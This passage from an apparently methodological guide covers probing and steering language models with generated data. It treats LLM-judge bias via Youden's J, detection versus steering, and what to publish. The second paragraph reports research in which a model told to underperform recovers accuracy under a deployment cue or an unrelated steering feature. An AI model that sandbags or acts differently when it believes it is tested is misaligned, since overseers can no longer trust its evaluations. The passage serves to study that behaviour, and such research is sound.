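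The denominator is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. A small $J$ magnifies any error in the other numbers. $J$ can also depend on the source of the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark two models' answers to the same biology questions, and $J$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one model's values for both can reverse a comparison between them. Steered text often reads differently from ordinary text, so the researcher should estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately for steered and unsteered replies.

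Directions often perform differently at detection and steering, as Nguyen and colleagues' test detector did. It clearly beat counting special characters (an AUROC of 0.598) and random directions (0.517), but steering with its direction barely improved the accuracy of a model told to underperform. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, and steering with an autoencoder feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. An apparently unrelated direction can therefore have a larger effect than the intended one, so the researcher should also compare her direction with learned directions for other concepts. If her direction had failed to steer the model, she could still have used it as a detector.

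### What to publish

A paper that relies on generated data should include:

- the definition of the concept, the full prompts, and the versions and settings of the generator and the judge
- the number of texts removed at each step and the reasons
- the size of the hand-checked sample, the errors by class and length with intervals, and the agreement between human readers
- the scores of the length, bag-of-words and random-model baselines on the same test texts as the probe
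- how the data were split and how the layer was chosen
- separate results for hard negatives, crossed examples, another generator and natural text, with the range over several sets of prompts
- steering results with control directions, and the judge's accuracy on steered text
- the texts themselves, including the rejected ones, with labels for pair, topic and source
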